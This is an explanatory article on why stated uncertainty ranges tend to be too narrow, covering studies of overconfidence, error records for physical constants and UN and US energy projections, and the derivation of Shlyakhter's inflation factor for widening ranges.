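# Widening stated uncertainty ranges by the record of past errors

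## What a stated range claims, and how often such claims have failed

Scientists, engineers and forecasters often estimate an unknown quantity with a range instead of a single number. They might say that a dam will cost between 300 and 450 million dollars, or that a particle's mass lies between two values, and they usually attach a probability to the range, most often 90% or 95%. Users learn from the range where the quantity probably lies and how uncertain the expert is about it. Someone deciding how high to build a sea wall may depend more on that uncertainty than on the likely value.

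Stated ranges tend to be too narrow. Psychologists have found this in people's answers to general-knowledge questions, and researchers who study measurement have found it in the published constants of physics. In a small literature, risk analysts measure and correct this tendency by collecting past estimates whose true values later became known, checking how often and by how much the ranges missed those values, and widening new ranges to match. Alexander Shlyakhter, a nuclear physicist who had turned to the study of risk, proposed the best-known rule of this type in the early 1990s. The same reasoning bears on expert estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, where nobody has a record of similar events to check the estimates against.

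### From a standard deviation to a 95% range

Someone who gives a 90% range claims that it has a 90% chance of containing the true value. One miss does not refute the claim, since a 90% range should miss one time in ten. Testing the claim requires many ranges from the same source. About 90 of every 100 should contain the true value, whether a formula or an expert produced them.

Many ranges start from a best estimate and a standard deviation, which measures the typical size of an error (the square root of the average squared error). Turning a standard deviation into a range with a given chance requires an assumption about how errors spread out around zero. The usual choice is the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, also known as the Gaussian. If x is the error counted in standard deviations, the height of the curve at x is

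p(x) = (1/√(2π)) · e^(−x²/2)

and the area under the curve between two points is the chance that the error falls between them. Between −1.96 and +1.96 the area is 0.95. That is the whole reason why a 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations to each side of the estimate. Other chances have other multiples:

| Standard deviations to each side | Chance that the truth lies inside | Chance of a miss |
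|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 1 | 68% | about 1 in 3 |
| 1.64 | 90% | 1 in 10 |
| 1.96 | 95% | 1 in 20 |
| 2.33 | 98% | 1 in 50 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 1 in 370 |
| 5 | 99.99994% | 1 in 1.7 million |

Because x is squared in the exponent, the chance of a miss under a normal distribution falls rapidly as the range widens, from about one in 20 at two standard deviations to about one in 1.7 million at five. Particle physicists accept a discovery only beyond five standard deviations. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2017) traces that convention to their repeated failures to confirm earlier, weaker results. A much lower threshold would have been enough if large errors were as rare as the normal distribution implies.

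The meaning of a published "±" varies by field. In some fields it is one standard deviation; Bailey notes that particle physicists and medical researchers often give the bounds of a 68.3% or a 95% range. If the distribution is assumed to be normal, a 90% range is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so a 90% range from 20 to 53 implies a standard deviation of about 10.

### Coverage, surprises and normalised errors

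The coverage of a set of stated ranges is the share of them that turned out to contain the true value. An outcome outside its range is a surprise. Both depend only on hit or miss, which throws away a good deal: a cost that overshoots its range by a dollar counts the same as one that overshoots tenfold. The normalised error keeps that information. Shlyakhter and Kammen (1992), in *Estimating the Range of Uncertainty in Future Development*, define it as

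x = (a − A)/Δ

where a is the true value, A the estimate and Δ the standard deviation that came with the estimate. An x of 3 means that the truth lay three stated standard deviations above the estimate, whether the quantity was a lifetime in nanoseconds or a population in millions.

Suppose a construction firm has finished five projects, each with a cost estimate in millions of dollars (the figures are invented):

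| Estimate | Stated standard deviation | 95% range | Actual cost | x | Surprise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 80.4 to 119.6 | 130 | 3.0 | yes |
| 40 | 5 | 30.2 to 49.8 | 37 | −0.6 | no |
| 250 | 20 | 210.8 to 289.2 | 274 | 1.2 | no |
| 12 | 1 | 10.0 to 14.0 | 14.5 | 2.5 | yes |
| 60 | 8 | 44.3 to 75.7 | 64 | 0.5 | no |

Three of the five ranges held the actual cost, so coverage was 60% against a claimed 95%. Five projects is a tiny sample, but if each range had a 95% chance of holding the actual cost and the projects were independent, two or more misses would happen only about 2% of the time. If the stated standard deviations were right, the root mean square of the normalised errors x (square the values, average them, take the root) should be near 1. It is 1.86, so the firm's typical error was nearly twice what it had stated. Four of the five errors are also positive, which hints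 at a habit of estimating low. Raising the estimates would correct that separate fault better than widening the ranges.

### What people do when asked for a 90% range

For decades, psychologists have tested stated ranges by asking people for the likely values of quantities that the experimenter can look up, such as the distance between two places. *Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft chapter from the US Climate Change Science Program (CCSP), summarises studies that used several methods of questioning. Ranges that should have held half of the true values typically held 20 to 40% of them. Ranges that should have held 98% missed 5 to 50%, rather than 2%.

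Ranges with a claimed chance of 90% do no better. *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* reports a 2024 experiment in which such ranges contained the true value about 30 to 34% of the time on average, depending on the instructions participants received. Everyone then made a second estimate, some after a prompt to consider the opposite of what they first thought, and the ranges contained the true value hardly more or less often than before.

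Experts' ranges contain the outcome more often than laypeople's do, but less often than the experts expect. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, a 2021 study, compared year-end outcomes with ranges that experts had expected to be right 75% of the time. Fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside them. Laypeople did worse, including those who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test. The study had only four such questions, all about one pandemic, and a severe year pushes every answer in the same direction, so it is closer to one test than four. Still, infections and deaths exceeded most of the experts' predictions, whereas the 2014 Ebola outbreak was milder than experts had predicted, so a general lean towards optimism or pessimism cannot explain both.

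Why people do this remains in dispute. One explanation is that they call too few possibilities to mind. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a model of human judgement, treats a person's range as the spread of a small mental sample, which understates the spread of the values it was drawn from. If a person thinks of four plausible values and reports the lowest and highest, the range will contain the true value only 60% of the time, even if the four are a perfectly fair sample. Reaching 90% this way takes nineteen values. The model also fits the finding that people who judge somebody else's ready-made range are roughly right about its chance of containing the true value.

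A rival account is that people asked for 90% ranges don't actually give them. In an essay written with a co-author, the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern argues that they offer a guess that balances accuracy against being informative, as they would in conversation. Several findings suggest that the stated 90% should not be taken at face value. People give ranges of about the same width whether the experimenter asks for 50%, 90% or 99%. When one study asked participants how many of their own ten 90% ranges were correct, the average answer was six. The form of the question also matters. In another study, 80% ranges held the truth 39% of the time when participants named a range outright, and 57% when they named the lower and upper limits in separate questions. In *Wide of the mark*, Moore, Carter and Yang (2015) tested people on chance events with known probabilities. They also question whether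 low hit rates come simply from drawing ranges too narrowly, and call the phenomenon the "most robust and least understood form of overconfidence".

The cause is of limited importance for correcting ranges, because ranges that contain the true value 40% of the time mislead a reader who takes them for 90% ranges, whatever led people to give them. But the difference between 39% and 57% suggests that a correction based on answers to one form of question may be badly wrong for another.

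### The same fault in the constants of physics

Conversational habit is a poor excuse for a physicist publishing the charge of the electron, because the number comes with a formal statement of uncertainty and other physicists will build on it. The first well-known study of how accurate such statements had been was *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, by Max Henrion and the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1986, reprinted 2002). It describes Robert Millikan's oil-drop experiment of 1912, which measured that charge. Fifteen years later his result turned out to be off by 0.6%. That error was small, but it was three of his standard deviations, and under a normal distribution a miss at least that large happens only once in 370 tries.

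Henrion and Fischhoff compared whole series of published estimates with the best modern values. For the speed of light, they used "recommended values", which experts produce by weighing all the available measurements and trying to allow for every source of uncertainty. According to CCSP, the one-standard-deviation error bar on the recommended value excluded today's figure for about 25 years in the early twentieth century. A bar of that size should miss the true value about a third of the time, and successive recommendations draw on much of the same data, so this is weaker evidence than 25 separate misses would be. It still shows how long an error can persist even when people are looking for it. The recommended values of Planck's constant, Avogadro's number and the electron's mass and charge had similar histories.

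Henrion and Fischhoff took 306 particle measurements from a 1975 compilation, 92 lifetimes and 214 masses, and compared them with the values accepted in 1982. According to Shlyakhter and Kammen, the accepted value fell outside the 98% range for 7% of the measurements. That is about 21 measurements, more than three times the six expected, even though the physicists did far better than most participants in the laboratory studies.

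### Why more data does not cure it

Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge was wrong because he used an incorrect value for the viscosity of air. Measuring more oil drops would not have corrected the error, since he used the same value for every drop.

Systematic error pushes every reading the same way. Random error is the scatter between readings, and averaging divides it by the square root of the number of readings. If a laboratory balance reads half a gram heavy and its readings scatter with a standard deviation of 1 gram, averaging 100 weighings reduces the random error to 0.1 gram and averaging 10,000 reduces it to 0.01 gram, but the half-gram error remains. If the experimenter reports only this random error, the true weight lies about 5 stated standard deviations from the estimate after 100 weighings and about 50 after 10,000. The stated range therefore becomes much more misleading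 with more data, even though the estimate improves slightly.

Careful experimenters add an allowance for systematic error, but they have to judge its size. W. J. Youden, a statistical adviser at the US National Bureau of Standards, recognized this difficulty a generation before Henrion and Fischhoff. In *Systematic errors in physical constants*, Youden (1961) points out that a laboratory often bases its "±" on a series of its own observations under carefully controlled conditions. Such a figure measures how closely the laboratory's own observations agree with each other.

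Agreement between experiments does not guarantee accuracy either. Henrion and Fischhoff cite six measurements, all from before 1973, of the degree to which certain particle decays violate a symmetry between matter and antimatter. The six agreed reasonably well with one another, but later, more accurate measurements differ from their average by about seven standard deviations. Nobody has found an explanation in how the experiments were done.

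Blunders, such as a slip in a formula, a wrong unit or a mistaken belief, are a third kind of error. Someone else repeating the work may expose a blunder, but averaging in more readings will not shrink it. Other errors come from influences that nobody has thought of. Bailey gives the example of LEP, a large particle collider, where physicists measured the mass of the Z boson for five years without knowing that local trains were affecting their results. Current leaking from the electric railway was flowing through the collider's vacuum pipe and disturbing its magnetic field. Researchers look for such influences by changing the conditions and seeing whether the result changes. They will usually miss a small error this way, because it shifts the result by no more than the scatter they already expect.

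### Using past failures to widen the next range

Nobody could have put the trains into an uncertainty calculation before knowing about them, but one can know how often something of that sort has happened before. The central proposal is to use the known failure rate of past ranges of a certain kind to widen the next one until, going by the record, it would fail only as often as it is supposed to. The inflation factor is the number that multiplies the range's width. In the example of the construction firm, the crudest rule would multiply the next standard deviation by 1.86, so an estimate of 100 million with a 95% range of roughly 80 to 120 million would get a range of 64 to 136 million. *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (Shlyakhter, 1994) applied the idea to records of physical measurements, national population projections and forecasts for the US energy sector. In a 1994 book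 chapter, Shlyakhter also recommends a default safety factor as a hedge against errors that nobody suspects. These corrections assume that the next estimate resembles the ones in the record.

Shlyakhter came to the subject from physics. He took his doctorate at the Leningrad Nuclear Physics Institute in 1979, worked there until 1988 and joined Harvard the following year. The papers listed on *Alexander Shlyakhter's home page* begin with a 1976 letter to *Nature*, which used the remains of a natural nuclear reactor at Oklo, in Gabon, to test whether the constants of nuclear physics change over time. The later ones deal with Chernobyl, radiation and cancer, energy forecasts and climate change, where decisions often depend on an outcome far from the best estimate. Shlyakhter and Kammen open with such a case, asking how likely a sea-level rise of 150 centimetres by 2050 is if a model predicts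 33, give or take 32. If the 32 is a standard deviation, the normal curve puts the chance at about 1 in 8,000. Physicists have missed by three standard deviations often enough to suggest that the chance is higher.

Estimates of AI catastrophe have the same character, but it is unclear how large a correction they need. There is no record of errors from past AI catastrophes, so the correction factor has to come from elsewhere. Its size depends greatly on whether AI forecasters are more like particle physicists, who were surprised 7% of the time when they claimed 2%, or the worst of the laboratory participants, who were surprised 50% of the time. Many of these estimates are also single probabilities, which can't be stretched like a range of lengths or costs and have to be converted to log-odds first.

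The corrected range may also be too wide to be useful. By the estimates that Mandelkern and his co-author cite, people would have to make their intuitive ranges 5 to 17 times wider for them to contain the right answer 90% of the time. A dinner guest who did so would say they'll arrive "between 5 and 8" instead of around half past five. An estimate of AI catastrophe that ran from almost zero to almost certain would be just as hard to prove wrong, but a government could do very little with it.

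## Collecting past errors and putting them on one scale

An error record lists past estimates, each with the uncertainty its author stated and the value that later proved correct. These records are easiest to compile in physics. The mass of the electron does not change from decade to decade, physicists attach a standard deviation to nearly every result, and later instruments are often so much more accurate that their readings can be treated as the true values. Forecasts of population or energy use have few of these advantages, so an analyst has to make several debatable choices before putting the forecast errors on the same scale.

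### Pairing an old measurement with a better one

Shlyakhter recorded each measurement on its own line with its value, stated standard deviation and date. For each quantity, he paired the earliest measurement with the most recent one, treated the most recent one as the true value, and calculated the normalised error x using the earliest measurement's standard deviation.

In 1961, for example, the recommended value for the electron's mass was 0.510976 million electronvolts (a unit physicists use for the masses of particles), with a standard deviation of 0.000007. By 1990 it was 0.51099906, with a standard deviation of 0.00000015. Dividing the difference, 0.000023, by the 1961 standard deviation gives x = 3.3. The old value was wrong by less than 0.005%, yet under a normal distribution an error of at least 3.3 standard deviations should occur only about once in 1,000 cases.

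The later value also has an error, which contributes to the difference. Shlyakhter therefore kept a pair only if the old standard deviation was at least four times the new one. For the electron's mass, the ratio is 47. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so at a ratio of four the typical x is too large by a factor of √(1 + 1/16), or about 1.03. Shlyakhter, in *Statistics of Past Errors as a Source of Safety Factors*, accepts this 3% bias as small. But the calculation assumes that the new standard deviation is correct. If the later experimenters had understated theirs by a factor of three, the bias would be 25%.

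Shlyakhter also discarded any pair whose x was 10 or more in either direction, reasoning that the old measurement probably contained a major mistake. He found that changing either threshold had little effect on the distribution of the remaining physical errors.

The method had a precedent at the Leningrad institute where Shlyakhter used to work. In 1973 A. P. Bukhvostov compared the values of 235 properties of elementary particles in a 1964 compilation with those in one from 1972. According to Shlyakhter and Kammen, 181 passed the four-to-one test, and some of the errors exceeded five standard deviations, which would almost never happen under a normal distribution.

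### Counting the errors beyond each size

Once every error is a value of x, an analyst can compare records by plotting, for each size, the share of errors at least that large, ignoring the sign. The construction firm's five errors were 3.0, 2.5, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.5 standard deviations, so 60% exceed one standard deviation and 40% exceed two. Under a normal distribution, those shares would be 32% and 5%. Shlyakhter drew such plots with a logarithmic vertical axis, on which each step down means a tenfold smaller share. On this scale, the normal curve bends downwards increasingly steeply, whereas the errors he collected fall close to a straight line.

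He had three sets of physical measurements: 79 pairs of masses and lifetimes of elementary particles, 185 pairs of magnetic moments of atomic nuclei, and 76 pairs of neutron scattering lengths, which describe how strongly a nucleus deflects slow neutrons. Depending on the set, between 15 and 30% of the errors exceeded two standard deviations, compared with 5% under a normal distribution. About 5% exceeded four standard deviations, roughly 700 times the share expected under a normal distribution.

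That last figure rests on few cases, since five per cent of 340 pairs is 17, and in each of the two smaller sets it is only about four. Under a normal distribution we would expect none, so the excess is certainly real, but its size is a rough estimate. The size also depends on who compiles the record. In their 1992 paper, Shlyakhter and Kammen found 16% of particle measurements outside the 98% range, more than twice the 7% that Henrion and Fischhoff had found with a different selection of particles and years.

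Shlyakhter also checked whether routine environmental measurements were any better. Laboratories seldom measure the same sample twice, but lawyers preparing for litigation had asked for repeat measurements of soil from around a former uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio. These gave him about 200 pairs covering three uranium isotopes, and the errors were distributed much like those in nuclear physics. The original analysts had overlooked the uncertainty in how much uranium their chemical procedure leached out of the soil. As with Millikan's value for the viscosity of air, such a mistake can affect every sample, so the 200 pairs may amount to far fewer independent errors. Shlyakhter also divided the difference within each pair by the original measurement's standard deviation alone. If the repeat measurements were no more precise than the originals, that would make the typical x 41% too large even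 if every stated standard deviation was right.

### When the accepted value moves

Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, tested whether physicists judge their uncertainty better as they gain experience with a quantity. He used successive measurements of the lifetime of the free neutron, which decays after about 15 minutes on average, and took a weighted average of four measurements made in 1990 as the true value. The errors in seconds shrank over the years, but the stated uncertainties shrank about as fast, so the normalised errors did not fall, and many exceeded two standard deviations.

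The accepted value has since changed. The Particle Data Group's *n MEAN LIFE*, a running list of the measurements, now gives 878.3 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The most precise results of 1989 and 1990 were close to 888. The table compares six of the older measurements with each value. Where experimenters gave two errors, the table combines them.

| Year | Measured lifetime (seconds) | x if the truth is 888 | x if the truth is 878.3 |
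|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 918 ± 14 | −2.1 | −2.8 |
| 1978 | 881 ± 8 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| 1980 | 937 ± 18 | −2.7 | −3.3 |
| 1986 | 903 ± 13 | −1.2 | −1.9 |
| 1989 | 887.6 ± 3.0 | 0.1 | −3.1 |
| 1990 | 893.6 ± 5.3 | −1.1 | −2.9 |

The list has twelve measurements from 1972 to 1990. Two of them are more than two standard deviations from 888 seconds, and five are that far from today's value. The 1989 experiment almost exactly matches 888 seconds but is three standard deviations from today's value. Its corrections for neutrons lost during storage explain part of that gap. In 2012 physicists reworked them and got 882.5 seconds from the same raw data. A record compiled soon after the measurements it covers can therefore miss errors that the old and new experiments share, which makes the experts look better than they are.

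Even the current value may not be final. Physicists measure the neutron's lifetime in two ways, according to NIST, the US standards institute. One group counts the protons that appear as neutrons decay in a beam, and another confines neutrons in a vessel and counts how many are left after various times. The Particle Data Group's average uses only vessel measurements. The best beam result, from 2013, is 887.7 seconds, about four combined standard deviations above that average. Unless unknown physics explains the difference, at least one group has a large error that it has not found.

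The four-to-one rule can also keep a large error out of the record. Patrignani (2017) notes that the accepted lifetime had dropped by 5.5 seconds since 2010, or 6.9 of the old standard deviations. The old standard deviation was 0.8 seconds and the new one 1.0, so the pair would fail Shlyakhter's test. The rule selects quantities on which experimenters have made great progress, so it can exclude those where a hidden error has stalled progress.

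Some quantities are never measured more accurately later. When Shlyakhter tried his method on 31 studies of leukaemia among workers exposed to electromagnetic fields, he therefore had to assume a true value. He assumed a relative risk of 1, which means that exposed workers fall ill as often as others. Because relative risk is a ratio, he used its logarithm, which puts a doubling and a halving equally far from no effect. One study of electricians gave a relative risk of 3.0, with a 95% range from 1.3 to 7.0. The logarithms of these limits are 0.26 and 1.95. Dividing the distance between them by 3.92, the number of standard deviations in a 95% range, gives a standard deviation of 0.43. The logarithm of the estimate is 2.56 standard deviations above zero.

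Taken together, the studies' deviations from "no effect" looked much like the errors in physical measurements. This could happen if the fields are harmless and epidemiologists understate their uncertainty about as much as physicists do, but it could also happen if the risk is real. Shlyakhter thought it premature to conclude that there was no risk. He proposed compiling a separate record from studies of exposures known to be harmless, to measure how far their results stray from "no effect".

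### Forecasts that come as low, reference and high

Official projections often consist of three figures: a reference projection R, a low one L and a high one U. The forecaster gets the low and high figures by running a model with different assumptions, such as slower or faster economic growth, and usually gives no probability that the outcome will fall between them. Shlyakhter and Kammen, in *Uncertainties in Modeling Low Probability/High Consequence Events*, supply one themselves. They assume that the range was meant to have a 68% chance of containing the outcome, as a normal distribution has within one standard deviation of its centre. Half the width of the range then serves as the standard deviation, and for a true value T

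x = 2(T − R)/(U − L)

If the reference figure is not in the middle of the range, the analyst divides the error by the width of the side on which the outcome fell: x = (T − R)/(U − R) for an outcome above the reference, and x = (T − R)/(R − L) for one below it. Suppose a planner projects that a town will have 50,000 people, with a low figure of 48,000 and a high one of 56,000. An outcome of 59,000 gives x = 9/6 = 1.5, and an outcome of 41,000 gives x = −9/2 = −4.5. Dividing by half the full width would have put both outcomes 2.25 standard deviations from the reference, although the planner had allowed far more room for growth than for decline.

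The authors treat each stated range as a 68% range, and every x in the record depends on that choice. For an outcome three half-widths from the reference, x is 3. It would be 5.9 if the range were read as a 95% range and 2.0 if it were read as a 50% range, which is how they read the population ranges in their 1992 paper. They note that assuming more than 68% would widen the gap between the errors and a normal distribution.

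The forecasters may not have meant their ranges as statements of probability. Kaack (2017) points out that energy scenarios are easy to misinterpret and typically do not reflect any treatment of probability. Shlyakhter's defence is that users treat them as if they did, and make decisions on the assumption that an outcome several ranges away is improbable. On that view, the projection records measure how wrong a reader who trusted the ranges would have been, not how overconfident the forecasters were. The physics records come closer to measuring overconfidence, because the experimenters stated the standard deviations themselves.

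The population record compares United Nations projections from the early 1970s with the figures for 1985. It began with 164 nations of more than 100,000 people. France had good statistics and no upheaval in those years, yet its x was −5.3, meaning that its population fell short of the reference figure by more than five times the margin the forecasters had allowed. Projections for a subset of 37 industrialised countries were only slightly better than for the rest.

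*Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data* (Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues, 1994) examined projections for more than 170 sectors of the US economy that produce or consume energy. It compared the 1983, 1985 and 1987 editions of the *Annual Energy Outlook*, the US Department of Energy's regular forecast, with what happened in 1990. Errors were somewhat smaller in the 1987 edition because 1990 was only three years away, but its ranges were also narrower, so the normalised errors were about the same in all three editions. Projections for broad groups of sectors were no more reliable, although one might expect individual errors to cancel out.

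The population and energy projections have much worse error records than the physical measurements. The curve Shlyakhter fitted to the population errors puts roughly a third of outcomes beyond three standard deviations, compared with 0.3% under a normal distribution. The curve for the energy errors is slightly wider.

He treats the energy errors as largely independent because they were about as often positive as negative and showed no strong trends. This is weak evidence, because a single surprise can produce errors of both signs. If oil became unexpectedly cheap, for example, users might burn more oil and less coal than projected. All the energy errors also concern one country in one year, so a few hundred of them are less informative about the next forecast than a few hundred unrelated errors would be.

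An earlier attempt shows how much the choice of true value and standard deviation can matter. In 1992 Shlyakhter and Kammen collected 69 estimates of US energy demand in the year 2000. Since 2000 had not arrived, they used the average of eight estimates from 1990 as the true value, and the scatter among forecasters writing at about the same time as the standard deviation. By this measure energy forecasters were about as overconfident as physicists. In the later comparison with real outcomes, they looked far more overconfident. Perhaps the forecasters of 1990 shared some of their predecessors' mistakes, or perhaps the disagreement between many forecasters gives a wider and more realistic range than one agency's low and high figures.

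### The errors left out

Discarding large errors does little harm in physics, if Shlyakhter is right that moving the threshold hardly changes the result. But it matters a great deal for projections, where he dropped countries with an x of 10 or more and energy sectors with an x above 100.

| Record | Cases | Left out as too large | Share left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN population, 133 countries kept | 164 | 31 | 19% |
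| UN population, 114 countries kept | 164 | 50 | 30% |
| US energy, 1983 edition | 182 | 47 | 26% |
| US energy, 1985 edition | 185 | 50 | 27% |
| US energy, 1987 edition | 177 | 47 | 27% |

The population record appears twice because the published papers keep different numbers of countries. Shlyakhter's book chapter and papers with Kammen keep 133, while Shlyakhter's main 1994 article keeps 114. All of them give the same threshold of 10, and none explains the difference. If that threshold accounts for every missing country, it excludes either about a fifth or nearly a third of the countries.

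Leaving out the largest errors makes the tail of the distribution too short and any inflation factor derived from it too small. With the omitted energy cases included, widening every range a hundredfold would still leave more than a quarter of outcomes outside. With the omitted countries included, widening every range tenfold would cover at most 81% of outcomes, or 70% if the lower count is right. No practical factor would raise coverage to 95% in either full record.

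Shlyakhter had reasons for the omissions. He and Kammen write that the excluded countries, some with an x as large as 300, included small nations that received or lost many refugees, places with doubtful censuses, and governments that had reported false figures for political reasons. In the energy record, errors above 100 were unlikely to come from uncertainty about the model's inputs. But a forecaster in 1972 did not know which countries would have refugees in 1985, and someone using an inflation factor today doesn't know whether the next forecast will be one of the cases Shlyakhter would have removed. He describes the factor as a way to include human error in the analysis of uncertainty, which is hard to reconcile with first removing the worst suspected human errors.

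A better argument for setting some of the energy cases aside is that their ranges were extremely narrow. If a sector's low and high figures differ by only 0.1% of the reference, an ordinary miss of 5% gives an x of 100. Such a narrow range probably means that the assumptions the modellers varied had almost no effect on that sector, and it would be unreasonable to widen every other sector's range a hundredfold because of it. Shlyakhter had to leave out sectors whose low and high figures were identical before counting, because he could not divide by zero, so the shares in the table understate the problem.

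An analyst can deal with such cases without looking at the outcome, because the width of a range is known on the day of publication. The analyst can set aside all ranges below some minimum width, including those that happened to be right, and tell users not to apply the factor to ranges that narrow. For errors that nobody could have recognised in advance, the analyst can report both a factor calculated from the ordinary errors and the share of cases in which the forecast failed altogether. A user of the UN projections would then learn that the projections needed wider ranges and that they had failed completely for at least one country in six.

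## Deriving Shlyakhter's inflation factor

The crude rule for the construction firm, which multiplies the next standard deviation by the size of a typical past error, assumes that errors still follow a normal distribution, only a wider one. Shlyakhter found that a normal curve fits the physical errors so poorly that he could rule it out, whatever standard deviation he chose. He therefore started from an assumption about what experts get wrong and derived a curve of a different shape. Bukhvostov had already sketched the argument in his 1973 study of particle measurements.

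### A standard deviation that is itself uncertain

The model assumes that the estimate is unbiased, so the truth is as likely to lie above it as below. It also assumes that the true standard deviation is t times the stated one, and that t varies from one estimate to the next. If the construction firm states a standard deviation of 10 million and t is 2, the true standard deviation is 20 million. An overrun of 40 million, which is four times the stated standard deviation, is twice the true one.

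For a known t, the normalised error x follows a normal distribution with standard deviation t:

p(x | t) = (1/(t√(2π))) · e^(−x²/(2t²))

Nobody knows t for a new estimate, so the analyst averages over its possible values, weighting each by how common it is:

p(x) = ∫ f(t) · p(x | t) dt

Averaging normal curves of different widths does not produce another normal curve. Suppose half of a group of stated standard deviations are right and the other half are too small by a factor of three. The typical error (the root mean square of x) is then 2.24. Under a single normal distribution of that width, about 0.03% of errors would exceed eight stated standard deviations. In the mixed group, about 0.4% do, more than ten times as many, and practically all of them come from the half with understated standard deviations.

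Shlyakhter allowed t to vary continuously. For f(t) he used a half-normal distribution, the right-hand half of a bell curve whose peak is at t = 1:

f(t) = √(2/π) · (1/u) · e^(−(t−1)²/(2u²)) for t above 1, and zero otherwise

The parameter u measures how much the stated standard deviations understate the true ones. If u is 0, every stated standard deviation is right and the errors are normally distributed. If u is 1, the true standard deviation is on average 1.8 times the stated one, and in about a third of cases it is more than twice the stated one. If u is 3, the average ratio is 3.4, and in about a third of cases the ratio is more than 4. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, suggest reading u loosely as the ratio of unsuspected errors to those the expert has allowed for.

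The formula gives no weight to values of t below 1, which would mean that the expert had overstated the uncertainty. Shlyakhter and Kammen considered this highly improbable. In an earlier version they had cut the curve off at t = 0, which allowed for some experts being too cautious. The later version can only widen a range, whatever the record contains. Hammitt and Shlyakhter acknowledge that forecasters are sometimes underconfident and suggest trying distributions that allow values between 0 and 1. They also point out that weather forecasters, who make many similar forecasts and soon learn the outcome, are about as accurate as they say they are. The value of u for these forecasters should therefore be close to 0.

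### Why the tail falls exponentially

An error of many stated standard deviations can occur if the stated standard deviation is right and the expert is extraordinarily unlucky, or if it is far too small and the expert is only moderately unlucky. The normal distribution allows only the first case. Shlyakhter's model allows both, and under it a very large error most likely results from a badly understated standard deviation combined with some bad luck.

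The exponents of the two curves show how the combination works. For large t, the chance of an understatement by a factor of t falls roughly as e^(−t²/(2u²)). The chance that the error then reaches x falls as e^(−x²/(2t²)). A larger t makes the first factor smaller and the second larger, and their product is greatest when t² = ux. Each exponent is then −x/(2u), so the product is

e^(−x/(2u)) · e^(−x/(2u)) = e^(−x/u)

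The exponent contains x where the normal distribution has x², which gives a straight line on the logarithmic plots Shlyakhter used to display his records.

For an error of 12 stated standard deviations with u = 3, the best combination is t = 6, because 6² = 3 · 12. The error is then two true standard deviations. Each of the two exponents is −2, for a total of −4. Under the normal distribution, the exponent would be −72. This calculation ignores the half-normal curve's starting point of 1 and the constants in front of the exponentials. With both included, the chance of an error of at least 12 stated standard deviations is about 1.3%.

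The exact chance of an error of at least x, in either direction, is

S(x) = ∫₁^∞ f(t) · erfc(x/(t√2)) dt

where the complementary error function, erfc, gives the chance that a normal error exceeds x/t true standard deviations. The integral has to be calculated numerically, but for u of at least 1 and x of at least 3, Shlyakhter offers a shortcut:

S(x) ≈ e^(−x/(0.7u + 0.6))

With u = 1 and x = 3, for example, the shortcut gives 10.0% and the integral 10.6%.

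### Estimating u from a record

Shlyakhter estimated u by finding the theoretical curve closest to his plot of past errors. Physical and environmental measurements gave a u of about 1, and population projections about 3. For the US energy projections, he drew a curve with u = 3.4, though he usually rounds this to 3.

An analyst can also get a rough value from a single point by turning the shortcut around:

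u ≈ (x/ln(1/S) − 0.6)/0.7

About 5% of the physical errors exceeded four standard deviations. The natural logarithm of 1/0.05 is 3.0, so u ≈ (4/3.0 − 0.6)/0.7, or about 1. Other measurements can give a much smaller u. In Henrion and Fischhoff's 306 particle measurements, 7% of the accepted values fell outside the 98% range. Solving the full integral for that share gives a u of about a third, which would make the inflation factor for a 95% range 1.3 instead of 2.

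The curves are also less certain in the tail. In Shlyakhter's book chapter, a formal test failed to reject an exponential distribution for the physical errors only when he left out errors above four standard deviations. With u = 1, a 99% range ends at 5.7 stated standard deviations, so it depends on a part of the curve that the test did not support. Distributions with even heavier tails are possible.

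For energy projections, a u of 3 is too small by one important measure, the average squared normalised error. Hammitt and Shlyakhter calculated an average of 668 for 382 projections of US energy demand in 1990. It would be 1 if the stated standard deviations were correct, and about 15 if u were 3. Without the 67 projections whose errors exceeded ten standard deviations, the average fell to 14.9, still above the 10.4 that the model predicts with the same cut-off. Squaring makes the largest errors count most, so u = 3 can describe most of the record well and still greatly understate the damage from the worst cases.

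### From u to an inflation factor

The inflation factor is the distance at which the new curve reaches a given chance, divided by the distance at which the normal curve reaches the same chance. With u = 3, a 95% range extends about 8.2 standard deviations to each side instead of 1.96, so the factor is about 4.2.

Shlyakhter and Kammen print factors for 95% ranges of 1.9, 3.0, 4.1 and 5.2 for u = 1, 2, 3 and 4, which they read off a graph. Calculating them numerically gives slightly different values, and extends them to other claimed chances:

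| Claimed chance | Factor for u = 1 | Shortcut | Factor for u = 3 | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 1.7 | outside its range | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 95% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| 99% | 2.2 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 4.8 |

The factor grows with the claimed chance because the exponential tail falls much more slowly than the normal one. Going from a 95% to a 99% range means widening it by 31% under a normal distribution, but by 57% with u = 3. If an analyst applied the factor for 68% ranges, 3.0, to a 99% range, the true value would fall outside the widened range nearly 6% of the time. A factor is therefore incomplete without its claimed chance, and a single factor for all ranges falls furthest short for those with a high claimed chance, which are used when rare outcomes matter.

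The construction firm's typical error of 1.86 is about what u = 1 implies, although five projects are far too few to estimate u. The firm's next estimate is 100 million, with a stated standard deviation of 10 million. With u = 1, the 95% range would run from 61 to 139 million, slightly wider than the crude rule's 64 to 136 million. The difference is larger for the 99% range, which would run from 43 to 157 million instead of 52 to 148 million.

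When a forecast gives low, reference and high values, Shlyakhter and Kammen multiply the distance from the reference to each limit separately by the inflation factor, which preserves any asymmetry in the range. The United Nations projected that France would have 58.9 million people in 2005, with a range of 58.0 to 59.7 million. With a factor of 4.1, the range becomes 55.2 to 62.1 million.

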